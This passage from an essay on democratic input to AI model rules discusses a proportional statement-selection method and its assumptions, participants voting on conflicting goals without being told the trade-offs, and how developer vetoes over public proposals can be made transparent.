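If 20 people would all rate some possible statement at least 4 out of 5, even one nobody has written, then at least one of them is guaranteed to receive a statement they rate at least 4. At the start of the first round in which the organisers assigned a statement to any of the 20, all of them were still available, so the model could have chosen the statement they all rate at least 4. If it chose a different one, even the least enthusiastic person who received it must rate it at least 4, and so must any of the 20 who received it.

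If 60 people want a casual assistant and 40 want a formal one, this method can select three statements that represent the first group and two that represent the second. Group-aware consensus would reject both positions, because each group opposes the other's. Consensus is suited to choosing rules for a single model that everyone has to share, whereas a proportional set of statements describes the range of people's preferences, which is more useful to a developer who can offer several styles.

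The guarantee assumes that the language model can find the best statement for any group and correctly predict how each person would rate it, and that a rating of 4 means the same to everyone. Real language models can only approximate the first two conditions. A model that rarely expresses traditional values, like those that Zhang and colleagues tested, might miss the statement that 20 religious participants would have liked most and wrongly predict that they are satisfied with another. People's own ratings of the finished statements are an important check. In a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented. This is encouraging, but a vague statement can also make people feel represented, and the organisers chose the subject.

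### Proposals without the trade-offs

People who choose the questions themselves may ask for things that conflict. In PRISM, 49% asked for truthfulness and 23% for friendliness and care. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite research showing that training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate, but the survey didn't tell people this, so their answers can't show which they would give up. OpenAI's participants likewise judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a chatbot.

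Organisers can explain such trade-offs before people vote. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants how models actually behave and letting them discuss proposals, which Polis users in this project couldn't do. But whoever writes the explanation gains some of the agenda setter's power, since a briefing on the dangers of warm chatbots will produce different votes from one on loneliness. Discussion also takes time, so fewer people can participate, and those who do become less like the public they represent. Organisers could ask half the sample to vote before the briefing and half after it, which would at least measure its effect.

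### Who has to act on the result?

A developer can still reject proposals, however well it collects them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a broad group of staff approves the final text. The public can send feedback or take part in projects like the one above, but has no vote in that approval. OpenAI also expects public input to change its highest-level rules less often than its defaults.

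A company has good reasons to keep a veto, since participants can't see every risk and the company is responsible for what its models do. But a veto after the vote makes the result hard to interpret. If a developer adopts only the popular proposals it already favoured, its rules will look like the public's choice even though the public changed nothing. Coyne argues that annotators can probably have authority over a developer only if the developer consents to it. A developer could consent in advance by publishing a threshold before the vote and promising to adopt every proposal that passes it or explain each refusal. Outsiders could then count how many of the adopted proposals went against the developer's earlier position, which is the clearest sign that public input made a difference.
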